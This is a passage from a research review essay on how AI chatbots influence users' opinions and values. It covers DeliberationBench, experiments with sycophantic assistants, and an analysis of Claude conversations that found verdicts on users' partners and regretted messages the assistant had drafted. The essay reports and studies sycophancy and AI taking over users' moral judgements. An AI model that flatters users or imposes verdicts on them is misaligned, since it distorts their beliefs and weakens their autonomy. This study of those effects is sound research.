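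Despite the title, the experiment measured attitudes to particular acts, not values. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and these ratings changed far less consistently. Overall, they had moved slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the chats, but this effect was gone two weeks later. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot had no instructions about punishment and that people judge punishment partly on other grounds. Still, a lasting change in how much someone cares about fairness should affect more than a single rating of one manager. It should also change their view of a judge who hears a friend's case or a player who passes only to his friends. Both acts were among the eight, but the researchers did not test whether discussing one act changed the ratings of another.

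## Policy discussions with ordinary chatbots compared with citizen deliberation

The assistants in the experiments so far had instructions either to stay neutral or to favour one side. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested six chatbots that had neither instruction. They compared how people's opinions of policies changed after talking to a chatbot with how opinions changed when citizens discussed the same policies at a deliberative poll. They chose this comparison to tell good changes of opinion from bad ones without first deciding which opinions are right.

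### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers have since held more than 150, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*

One of the best known is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*. A polling organisation recruited 526 registered voters from a random sample of the country. The voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), then spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. They received briefing materials that gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal and that experts with opposing views had checked.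 They alternated between discussing the proposals in groups of about 13 and questioning panels of competing experts. The groups took no votes, and at the end everyone rated the proposals again in confidence. A control group of 844 people answered both surveys but did not attend the weekend.

Some opinions changed a great deal. One proposal was for the government to fund a bond for every newborn, to spend on education or other essentials from the age of 18. Average support for it fell from 6.82 to 3.51 among Democrats and from 2.68 to 1.35 among Republicans. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply.

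The discussions seem to change participants' views more than the reading does. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* summarises an experiment that separated the effects of discussion and reading within a deliberative poll. The discussions produced most of the change in views on revenue sharing. They had less effect on views about a planned airport expansion, probably because participants had already heard and talked a lot about it.

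### Four thousand conversations with chatbots

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine concern taxes, benefits, energy and elections, and the other 36 concern chatbots, for example whether they should be as humanlike as possible. The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States. Each person rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, talked with a chatbot and then rated the proposals again. The chatbots were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout.

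According to their supplement, Hewitt and colleagues instructed the models only not to reveal their name or maker. Participants started from a prewritten message, which they could edit, saying that they were taking a survey and wanted to explore their own views with the chatbot as a discussion partner. A chatbot may answer this request more cautiously than a blunt question about whether a wealth tax is a good idea, so the results may not apply to every political conversation. On average, the discussions lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

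A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked with a chatbot about travel instead. This was sensible because using a chatbot for ten minutes could alone change people's opinions of chatbots. But Hewitt and colleagues also conclude that the changes did not come from people thinking about the issue independently. The travel group can't show that, because its members had little reason to think about taxes while discussing holidays. A group that wrote down its thoughts on the issue without getting replies would have tested this, but neither this experiment nor the advice experiment had one.

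### How far opinions moved

About 44% of the people who discussed a policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, their ratings changed by 0.94 points for the political proposals and 1.30 points for the proposals about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so if one person goes from 5 to 6 and another from 6 to 5, the average change is one point even though the average opinion stays the same.

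The figures of 0.94 and 1.30 also include random variation, because people asked the same question twice often give different answers. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, provide evidence of this from the 2023 poll on chatbots, which also took place in Brazil, Germany and Spain. They compared the order of people's opinions before and after, and their correlations imply that, on a typical question, the more favourable person became the less favourable one in about 31% of pairs in the control group and about 34% of pairs among people who deliberated. Those surveys were further apart than the ones in the chatbot experiment, so people had more opportunity to change their answers. Still, 0.94 and 1.30 are clearly too high as estimates of the chatbots' effect. Some of the change in the chatbot experiment was real, since opinions shifted significantly more than in the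 travel group. Hewitt and colleagues call the shifts modest compared with those in studies that instruct models to persuade.

Random variation mostly cancels out in averages, so the main analysis used the average change on each proposal. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction in the chatbot conversations as in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (*p* = 0.01). These p-values mean that chance alone would rarely produce such an association, but they don't measure how strong it is.

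The travel group showed no significant association, but it was only a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were less precise and an association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be more convincing. The 65 proposals are also not independent pieces of evidence. Three of them concern the same voting system in local, state and congressional elections, and anyone who changes their mind about one will probably change it about the others.

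The six models had similar effects. Opinions differed significantly between models on only one of the 12 topics, emission targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. However, with roughly 43 people per model on each topic, the experiment could only have detected fairly large differences. Participants did rate the models differently, finding DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rating GPT-5 lower than the others on most counts. As in the advice experiment by Rahman and colleagues, how much people liked a chatbot poorly predicted how much it influenced them.

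### The same direction, but no closer together

Opinions became more spread out after the chatbot conversations, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1 points, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03).

The rise in spread is weak evidence that chatbots push people apart, because it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). Some of the fall in the polls may have little to do with deliberation. Goyal and colleagues found that answers usually became less spread out when people took the survey again without deliberating. In the 2023 poll, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) typically fell by 5.8% in the control group and 9.3% among those who deliberated. For an initial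 standard deviation of 3 points, these are falls of about 0.09 and 0.14 points, so answering the survey twice could account for more than half of the apparent convergence. The narrowing of the gap between the parties is better evidence that deliberation has an effect. In America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues found that the gap narrowed significantly more than in the control group on most of the proposals that sharply divided the parties.

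Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have failed to close the gap because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or affirm users even when unwarranted, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that nobody in the conversation held the opposing view. Republicans at a deliberative poll have to listen to Democrats for a weekend, but with a chatbot they can spend all ten minutes on their own questions. Participants also wrote several messages about their own opinions, and repeatedly stating a view may make it more extreme.

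### Judging a change by the process behind it

*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a blog post by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, proposes that an AI's influence on a user should resemble the influence of a deliberative poll on the same topic. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that a fair discussion is a legitimate way to change someone's mind, even if they will never agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion. Deliberative polls give participants balanced information and make them listen to opponents. Hewitt and colleagues argue that participants who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise reasons they accept. It would therefore be somewhat reassuring if chatbots moved opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls, and a shift in the opposite direction should be investigated.

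This standard is procedural because it judges a change of view by the process that produced it. Sharma and colleagues instead ask whether a person's judgements are still authentically their own, which requires no comparison with a group.

The benchmark compares only results, so a chatbot could turn people against the bond for newborns by inventing a figure for its cost and still count as agreeing with the poll. The same average change can also result from very different processes. Suppose half of a population rates a policy 3 and half rates it 7. If discussion moves the opponents to 5, the average rises by one point and the two sides end up closer. If a chatbot instead moves the supporters to 9, the average rises by the same amount, but the sides end up further apart. Hewitt and colleagues partly address this by showing that the association with the polls also holds within each party and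 among people with similar initial opinions. That makes it less likely that the chatbots only encouraged people who already agreed, but it doesn't measure the quality of the arguments.

The conversations themselves would be better evidence of the process. *Deliberative Distortions* defines deliberation as a serious, open-minded and even-handed weighing of the merits, and treats it as a matter of degree. Goyal and colleagues had an AI model rate 6,232 statements from deliberative groups for how well speakers supported their points with examples. Researchers could rate chatbot conversations similarly and check whether users who changed their minds had considered both sides.

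The polls are also an imperfect standard of fairness. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. This is more awkward for the 2023 poll, which Meta, the maker of the Llama models, ran with Stanford and another partner. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that an advisory committee vetted the materials. After the event, the share of US participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. This may be a reasonable response to learning more about AI. But if AI companies' chatbots and a poll run with an AI company both made people more favourable to chatbots, the chatbots would score well on the benchmark for agreeing with the poll.

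The participants in that poll were also not a purely random sample. A polling firm interviewed 4,082 Americans who had signed up to its panel. It invited 968 of the 1,357 who expressed interest, and 393 took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match the population, but weighting by age or education cannot fully correct for an unusual willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

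### From policies to values

None of the 65 proposals measures a value. According to Fishkin and colleagues, Democrats who turned against expensive proposals were worried about the national debt. Someone could stop supporting the bond for newborns for this reason and still care about poor children as much as before. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary chatbots can change attitudes to policies, but provides no evidence on whether they change value priorities. It also measured opinions only right after the conversation, whereas Fishkin and colleagues mention that some effects of America in One Room faded and others were still visible more than a year later.

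Deliberative polls can cover questions closer to values. In a 2008 poll in Hungary, the Stanford lab reports, the share of participants who agreed that finding a job is one's own responsibility rose from 26% to 44%. But it is less clear that the polls would be a suitable standard for judging changes in values. Experts can tell someone with a job offer in another city what rents are like there, but they have no special authority on how much ambition should count against a partner's wishes. People may also find it harder to agree on what a fair process would be. Hewitt and colleagues concede that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democratic traditions, and that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not accept its idea of desirable influence.

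### One adviser for millions of people

A deliberation weekend with 526 people splits them into about 40 groups that talk separately. Goyal and colleagues studied 116 groups from a 2021 event at US colleges and universities, rating the statements in each group from 0 (opposed to a proposal) to 2 (in favour). In groups where the average rating was half a point higher, support for the proposal rose by about 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. Even people who had said nothing about the proposal moved with their group, though somewhat less. These are correlations, and some statements may have reflected opinions that had already changed.

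If groups do follow what their members happen to say, a good reply in one room can offset a misleading argument in another. A popular chatbot may give the same misleading argument to everyone who asks, and if other models have similar effects, switching to a competitor will not help. Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity between models encouraging. It is reassuring if the shared influence is good, but a shared mistake could affect a very large number of people and make their views less diverse. The contrast has limits, because every group in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing materials and a chatbot adapts its answers to each user.

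Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that models could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, so they recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model makes people's beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly. They warn developers not to train models to match the polls. A company could get a perfect score by instructing its chatbot to argue for whatever the poll participants concluded, but that would make it a directed assistant. A mismatch isn't always a fault, because a chatbot might give users better information than the poll did.

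The benchmark also needs new polls as the facts and the models change. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed too much since 2019. To avoid running a human experiment for every new model, they plan to test models on simulated users first and recruit people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to check the simulation against experimental data, but if those data cover only opinions on policies, the simulation could easily miss a change in values.

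## Repeated conversations with an assistant that agrees

Hewitt and colleagues suspected that sycophancy was one reason their chatbots failed to bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, but they did not test this. Other researchers have instructed assistants to agree with users and compared them with assistants that criticise or stay neutral. Unlike an assistant directed to argue for one side, an agreeing assistant adopts the user's view. It encourages ambition in ambitious users and caution in cautious ones, so users can move in opposite directions while the group's average stays the same. Most of these experiments therefore test whether people move further in the direction they already leaned or become more certain of their views.

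### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the forum's users had voted that these posters had. Participants read a reply that either defended the behaviour or criticised it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an agreeing or a critical assistant.

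Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the average rating after agreement minus the average rating after criticism.

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
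| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people knew more about their own quarrel than about one they had just read. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those the assistant had agreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those it had criticised.

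The comparison assistant disapproved of what people had done, so these differences do not show that agreement made people self-righteous. Criticism may have made them humbler while agreement had no effect. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

The label on the reply made no detectable difference to either rating. People trusted the advice more when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much when they thought an AI had. Knowing that a listener is a machine may therefore protect users less than the research on feeling heard suggests. However, these participants read a finished reply and had not described anything to its author, so the result is more about persuasion than a self-effect.

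Agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may partly explain why people felt more in the right. None of the three experiments measured values.

### Stronger opinions or milder ones

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four AI models. Brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. Participants also rated themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They enjoyed these conversations because the chatbot validated them, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

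These chatbots had instructions to agree. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the same research. In their own experiment, they gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and contributing to a common fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking with an ordinary assistant or one told to be more agreeable.

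The ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them, and its tone was flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

Users can still learn from a list of arguments that mostly supports their leaning. An assistant that gives 63% more arguments for the leaning than against it gives about sixteen supporting arguments for every ten opposing ones. A user who had already thought of most of the sixteen but few of the ten would learn more from the opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann favour an explanation of this kind, and it fits their finding that the conversations made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution.

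The extra-agreeable assistant brought people together less than the ordinary one, but it did not push them apart compared with having no conversation. Agreement therefore had an effect in the same direction that Cheng and Rathje and their colleagues found. Whether it looks harmful depends partly on the comparison, since an agreeing assistant can leave people more extreme than a critical one would but less extreme than no conversation would.

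The pattern was much the same in moral tasks as in others. Some of the moral tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, set self-interest against concern for others, which is closer to a conflict between values than a question about gun laws is. But participants had only just encountered these tasks and had no history with the stranger, so they may have been more open to new considerations than someone who has been angry with a brother for a month.

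### How chosen examples create certainty

An assistant can make someone more confident in a wrong idea without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain how in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a guessing game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. In this version the rule is that all three numbers are even, but most people guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that rise by two.

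Suppose a player considers the narrow rule and the true one equally likely, and one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by two. The player guesses the narrow rule, and the assistant offers 8-10-12. If this were a random example, it would be ten times as likely to rise by two under the narrow rule as under the true one, so it would be reasonable for the player's confidence in the narrow rule to rise from 50% to 91% (10 ÷ 11). A second such example, 14-16-18, would raise it to 99%.

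But the assistant chose both examples to fit the guess, and could have offered them under either rule. They don't favor one rule over the other, so the player should still be 50% confident in the guess. A random example would have had a nine in ten chance of ruling out the narrow guess, as 4-18-10 would.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. Suppose there are 100 such players, half of whom guess each rule, and the assistant always picks an example at random from those that fit the player's guess. The 50 who guess the narrow rule all become 91% confident in it. Of the 50 who guess the true rule, 45 see an example that excludes the narrow one, so their confidence in the narrow rule drops to 0%. The other five happen to see numbers that rise by two, and their confidence in the narrow rule also reaches 91%. The average confidence in the narrow rule is 55 × 10/11 ÷ 100,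 or exactly 50%. As a group, the players are no closer to the truth, although 95 of them are more confident in their first guess. This can happen even if no player is vain or biased, as long as they assume that the assistant's examples do not depend on what they said.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by having 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, players stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

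| Examples the player saw | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 offered by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default model had no instructions to please anyone, but people who played with it did about as badly as those who saw only confirming examples. In a fifth group, the model had instructions to praise players' thinking but none about which examples to choose, and 11.8% of players found the rule. Flattery is therefore probably not what misled people in this game.

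The results on confidence are clearer than those on accuracy. Contradicting examples did not reliably lead to more discoveries than confirming ones, so the evidence that selection hides the truth comes mainly from the group given random examples. That group also had the most people who failed to finish, and if baffled players tended to leave, its 29.5% discovery rate is too high. Most players who saw random examples ended up unsure of any rule, which is better than being confidently wrong, but they still had not found the answer.

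People support their values with beliefs that evidence can change, such as the belief that people who put their career first are glad of it later. This is true even though they don't discover how much ambition should count in their lives the way they discover a rule about numbers. If the person with the job offer says they are leaning towards the move, and the assistant responds with stories of bold moves that worked out well, the user may learn very little even if every story is true.

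This also reverses the experiments with Armin, in which speakers adjusted their words to the listener, because here the assistant adjusts to the user. Users may then mistake their own view repeated back for a second opinion, and any sense of shared reality based on it would feel like outside confirmation.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks to study the effects of continued agreement. The sample matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a group that used no assistant and completed only the first and last surveys.

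People with an assistant had four conversations a week, of 7 to 20 turns each. They chose topics from a list of 16, all about potentially unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues picked these topics because uncritical agreement could do harm there, so agreement may have less effect in conversations about recipes or spreadsheets.

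All three assistants used GPT-4o. The agreeing one had instructions to support the user's views and reasoning. For the neutral one, a second step removed any approving language from the model's replies. The challenging one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. None of them remembered earlier conversations, which rules out memory as a possible source of extra agreement. About 84% of the people with an assistant completed all twelve sessions.

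The table compares the agreeing assistant with the neutral one.

| Outcome | With the agreeing assistant | Effect size (*d*) | Statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between close people and the assistant as sources of advice | Smaller | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Lower | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | About the same | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | Slightly lower | 0.08 | No |
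| Intellectual humility | The same | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Slightly higher | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | Slightly higher | 0.11 | No |

Both reliable effects are small. The gap in advice-seeking narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 with the agreeing AI and 5.70 with the neutral AI. Agreement may have made people less satisfied with their social lives, or neutral conversations may have made them more satisfied. It is unclear which, because the group without AI did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction.

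Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to users comparing how well the AI and other humans understand them. People with the neutral assistant felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the agreeing assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt, and those who were already disappointed in their friends that week might also have felt better understood by the AI.

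### What three weeks of agreement did not change

If the four groups were of about equal size, the margin of error for each effect size in the table is roughly 0.15 in either direction. The null results for intellectual humility and time with others therefore make an effect as large as the one on satisfaction unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The two reliable effects could also be much closer to zero than 0.2, or considerably larger.

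Users' certainty about their views stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. After each session, those with the agreeing assistant were about as certain as those with the neutral one, but more certain than those with the challenging one. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also found a difference when they compared an agreeing assistant with one that pushes back.

This result seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Rathje and colleagues found after brief political conversations, and with the growing confidence in the guessing game. But people in the guessing game kept working on one problem, while people in the trial chose from many topics. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen to someone who discussed the same grievance twelve times, so it doesn't test the older findings that repeating an attitude makes it more extreme.

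Of the measures taken after each session, only people's sense of being understood by the AI rose over time. It rose with both the neutral and the agreeing assistant, but faster with the agreeing one. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and then persisted. A steady increase would have been more worrying for value drift, because one could expect it to continue. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the early shift would last, grow or fade over a year.

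Ibrahim and colleagues also considered whether users were less satisfied with their social lives because the assistant had turned them against particular people. In a separate experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with an agreeing or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, those who talked to the agreeing assistant did not blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism making people reconsider. However, the two teams asked different questions, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

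The trial did not measure values. The closest outcome was intellectual humility, which concerns how open people are to being wrong but does not show what they care about. The researchers found that the agreeing assistant's advice was more self-focused and less concerned with others than the other assistants' advice. Participants who used it therefore received advice that leaned towards the personal side of Schwartz's circle twelve times. A values questionnaire in the first and last surveys would have shown whether their priorities shifted in the same direction.

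### How much agreement people want

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of assistant, without labels and in random order, and then chose which one they would most like to continue with. The agreeing assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

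People do not seem to want ever more agreement, though. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered the extra-agreeable assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Users found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the default. They did not find the two versions told to be agreeable more respectful or more satisfying than the default.

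These results are consistent because the studies used different baselines. On a test in which users state an opinion, the default version in Naveed and Fain's study already agreed with 71.7% of them, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the most agreeable one. Ordinary assistants may therefore already agree about as much as people like. In the choice experiment, participants could not choose an ordinary assistant. The alternatives to agreement were a model with its approving language removed and one that argued back. A preference for agreement over those two does not show that users would choose flattery over the assistant they have now.

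Naveed and Fain detected no difference between the four versions in how often people changed their opinions, although with around 50 people per version they could have missed a moderate one. People who talked with the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked with the default. They also liked it less, though an assistant that makes its users doubt themselves may be helping them.

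### Friends as a check on drift

Friends and relatives can limit an assistant's influence by disagreeing with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that agreement from AI could weaken this protection. Nobody has tested whether this weakening would affect value drift, so the argument that follows is inference.

Suppose the person with the job offer talks with an agreeing assistant every few evenings and gradually comes to value their career most. A sister who has known them all their life might notice and remark that they used to turn down overtime to see their friends. An assistant without that history can't make the comparison. If the person no longer brings such questions to the sister, there may be nobody to point out the change.

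Some evidence supports the first step. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with an assistant and then think about raising it with someone they would normally ask. After a conversation in which the assistant agreed with them, people more often felt that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26) and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (*d* = 0.18). Both effects were somewhat larger when the other person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

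However, these are expectations after one conversation, and in the three-week trial people spent as much time with others as before. They may have talked about their dilemmas just as often, or met the same friends and kept the dilemmas to themselves. The trial's results do not show which happened.

Friends and relatives are also an inconsistent check. Friends often take a person's side in a quarrel, and may do so more readily than the Reddit strangers whose verdicts Cheng and colleagues used. Some relatives push their own values, like the stepfather in the advice experiment who wanted his stepson to study law. If the stepson relied less on his family, he would face less of that pressure, though he would also lose a check. Whether an agreeing assistant makes drift more likely would therefore depend on whom it replaces and whether that person would have objected.

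## Signs of distorted value judgement in 1.5 million conversations

In the experiments on agreement, researchers chose how the assistant behaved and usually what people discussed with it. Sharma and colleagues instead looked at what people ask of an assistant when nobody has set them a task. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

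They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their forest example, the person could mistake the forest for scrubland (a false belief) or come under pressure to rank economic needs first (a distorted value judgement). In a third version, the person still wants to protect the forest but is short of time and asks an assistant to write their public comment on the building project. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their values without changing their mind.

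Of these, only a distorted value judgement is directly relevant to value drift, and a single one may not change a person's lasting priorities. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values are, so they can rarely tell whether a judgement departs from them. Sharma and colleagues therefore rated each conversation's potential for distortion, meaning whether distortion could happen in that kind of conversation. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health, so the doctor could always do harm, but most doctors don't abuse that control.

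### How Claude rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries of similar cases. A small Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly technical or factual, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The table shows the scale for value judgements, with examples from the rating instructions.

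| Rating | Share of all conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all | The user is torn about confronting a friend, and the assistant asks what matters most to them in the friendship |
| Mild | About 1 in 70 | The user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant says it was immature |
| Moderate | About 1 in 210 | Over eight messages about a sister's wedding, the user keeps asking whether they are selfish or should feel guilty |
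| Severe | About 1 in 2,100 | The user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person |

Value judgements received a moderate or severe rating in 7,883 conversations, or about 1 in 190. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was more common than severe potential for distorted value judgements, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe potential for distorted actions was rarer, at about 1 in 6,000.

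The ratings depend on the user's behaviour as well as the assistant's. A conversation gets a mild rating if the user keeps pressing for a verdict on a minor matter, even if the assistant responds appropriately. The figures therefore reflect how often people try to hand over a value judgement at least as much as how often an assistant imposes one.

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven four-level scales, which covered the three kinds of distortion and four related factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was at most one level away in 96%. The 96% figure uses a lenient standard, since it counts "none" and "mild" as agreement. Because only one person rated the conversations, the check doesn't measure how closely two people would have agreed.

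Only about 700 of the 110,000 rated conversations received a severe rating for value judgements, so even a low error rate matters. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 300, about half of the 700 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule this out. In a separate test, the first filter also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have classed as moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

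### Asking for a verdict

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (9.5% in a chart published by Anthropic) had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, the highest rate of any topic. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. When this potential was for distorted value judgement, users most often wanted a judgement of someone in their lives. They also often asked whether they themselves had behaved well, or whether a relationship could work.

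In a typical severe case, a user described a partner's behaviour over dozens of messages and asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "is this manipulation". The assistant called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", told the user that they deserved better, and sometimes told them to leave. It rarely asked what the user valued in a relationship. Other users asked it to judge colleagues, parents or an affair they were having. Some users said they trusted its judgement, and one group of summaries includes the phrase "you're better at the moral math". Users rarely objected to its judgements.

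These accounts come from a language model's summaries of groups of conversations, and the researchers found during development that such summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts. The broad pattern is still credible, because users asked for moral verdicts in nearly all the groups. Anthropic concludes that these users let Claude judge for them, and that Claude did so without pushing them in a direction of its own, though it could have turned the question back to them.

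One group of summaries describes something closer to a change in values. Users asked the assistant about their spending, drinking, dating or careers, and it told them what they should do. According to the summary, they frequently adopted its moral language and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards. This resembles how people in the co-writing interviews took up a tool's ideas, but here the ideas were about how to live. The summary does not show whether the users kept to these standards after the conversation.

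### Regretted messages and missing regrets about values

The clearest signs of actual harm came from users who sent a partner, relative or former partner a text that Claude had written or coached them to write, then came back and said "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Regretted actions of this general kind appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million.

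A person who regrets a message in this way has noticed that it conflicts with what they care about, so their values were probably still intact. But *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of AI-assisted romantic messages, found that many users consider a message sincere if the feeling is theirs, even if an AI chose the words. One said, "It's still real if I mean what I'm saying". These users may be more interesting for the study of value drift, because someone who stands by a message is more likely to be influenced by having sent it.

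Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in the main sample in which a user's value judgement had actually become distorted, but they found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. The test for values was much stricter. A false belief counted if the user newly adopted it and stated it with conviction, whereas a value counted only if the user adopted it from the assistant and then, in the same conversation, regretted it and attributed it to the assistant's influence. This excluded anyone who was happy with a new value or regretted it only after the conversation. The researchers warn against treating the absence of cases as evidence that such distortion does not happen.

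### Higher approval and a rise over time

Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic between October 2024 and November 2025 by giving a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% had a thumbs up. That share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, across topics. It was well below average when users showed regret about something they had done, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

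The higher approval is unsurprising if users wanted a verdict and got one. They might also have approved of a reply that helped them work out their own view, but nobody offered them both. The higher approval suggests that an assistant's maker can't rely on complaints to find these conversations, and that training an assistant on immediate approval could encourage more of them.

In the same data, moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. This is partly because personal topics made up a growing share of the sample, but the rates also rose within those topics. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the new models alone are unlikely to explain it.

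Sharma and colleagues warn that the people who give feedback are not typical users, and that the mix of people giving it may have changed over the year. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or better models may have given people fewer technical failures to report, so that personal conversations made up more of the remaining feedback. This would fit with the share of thumbs up rising from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and with software development making up a shrinking share of the feedback. The rise in signs of distorted value judgement is therefore weak evidence that assistants were influencing people's values more than before.

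### Changes that the ratings would miss

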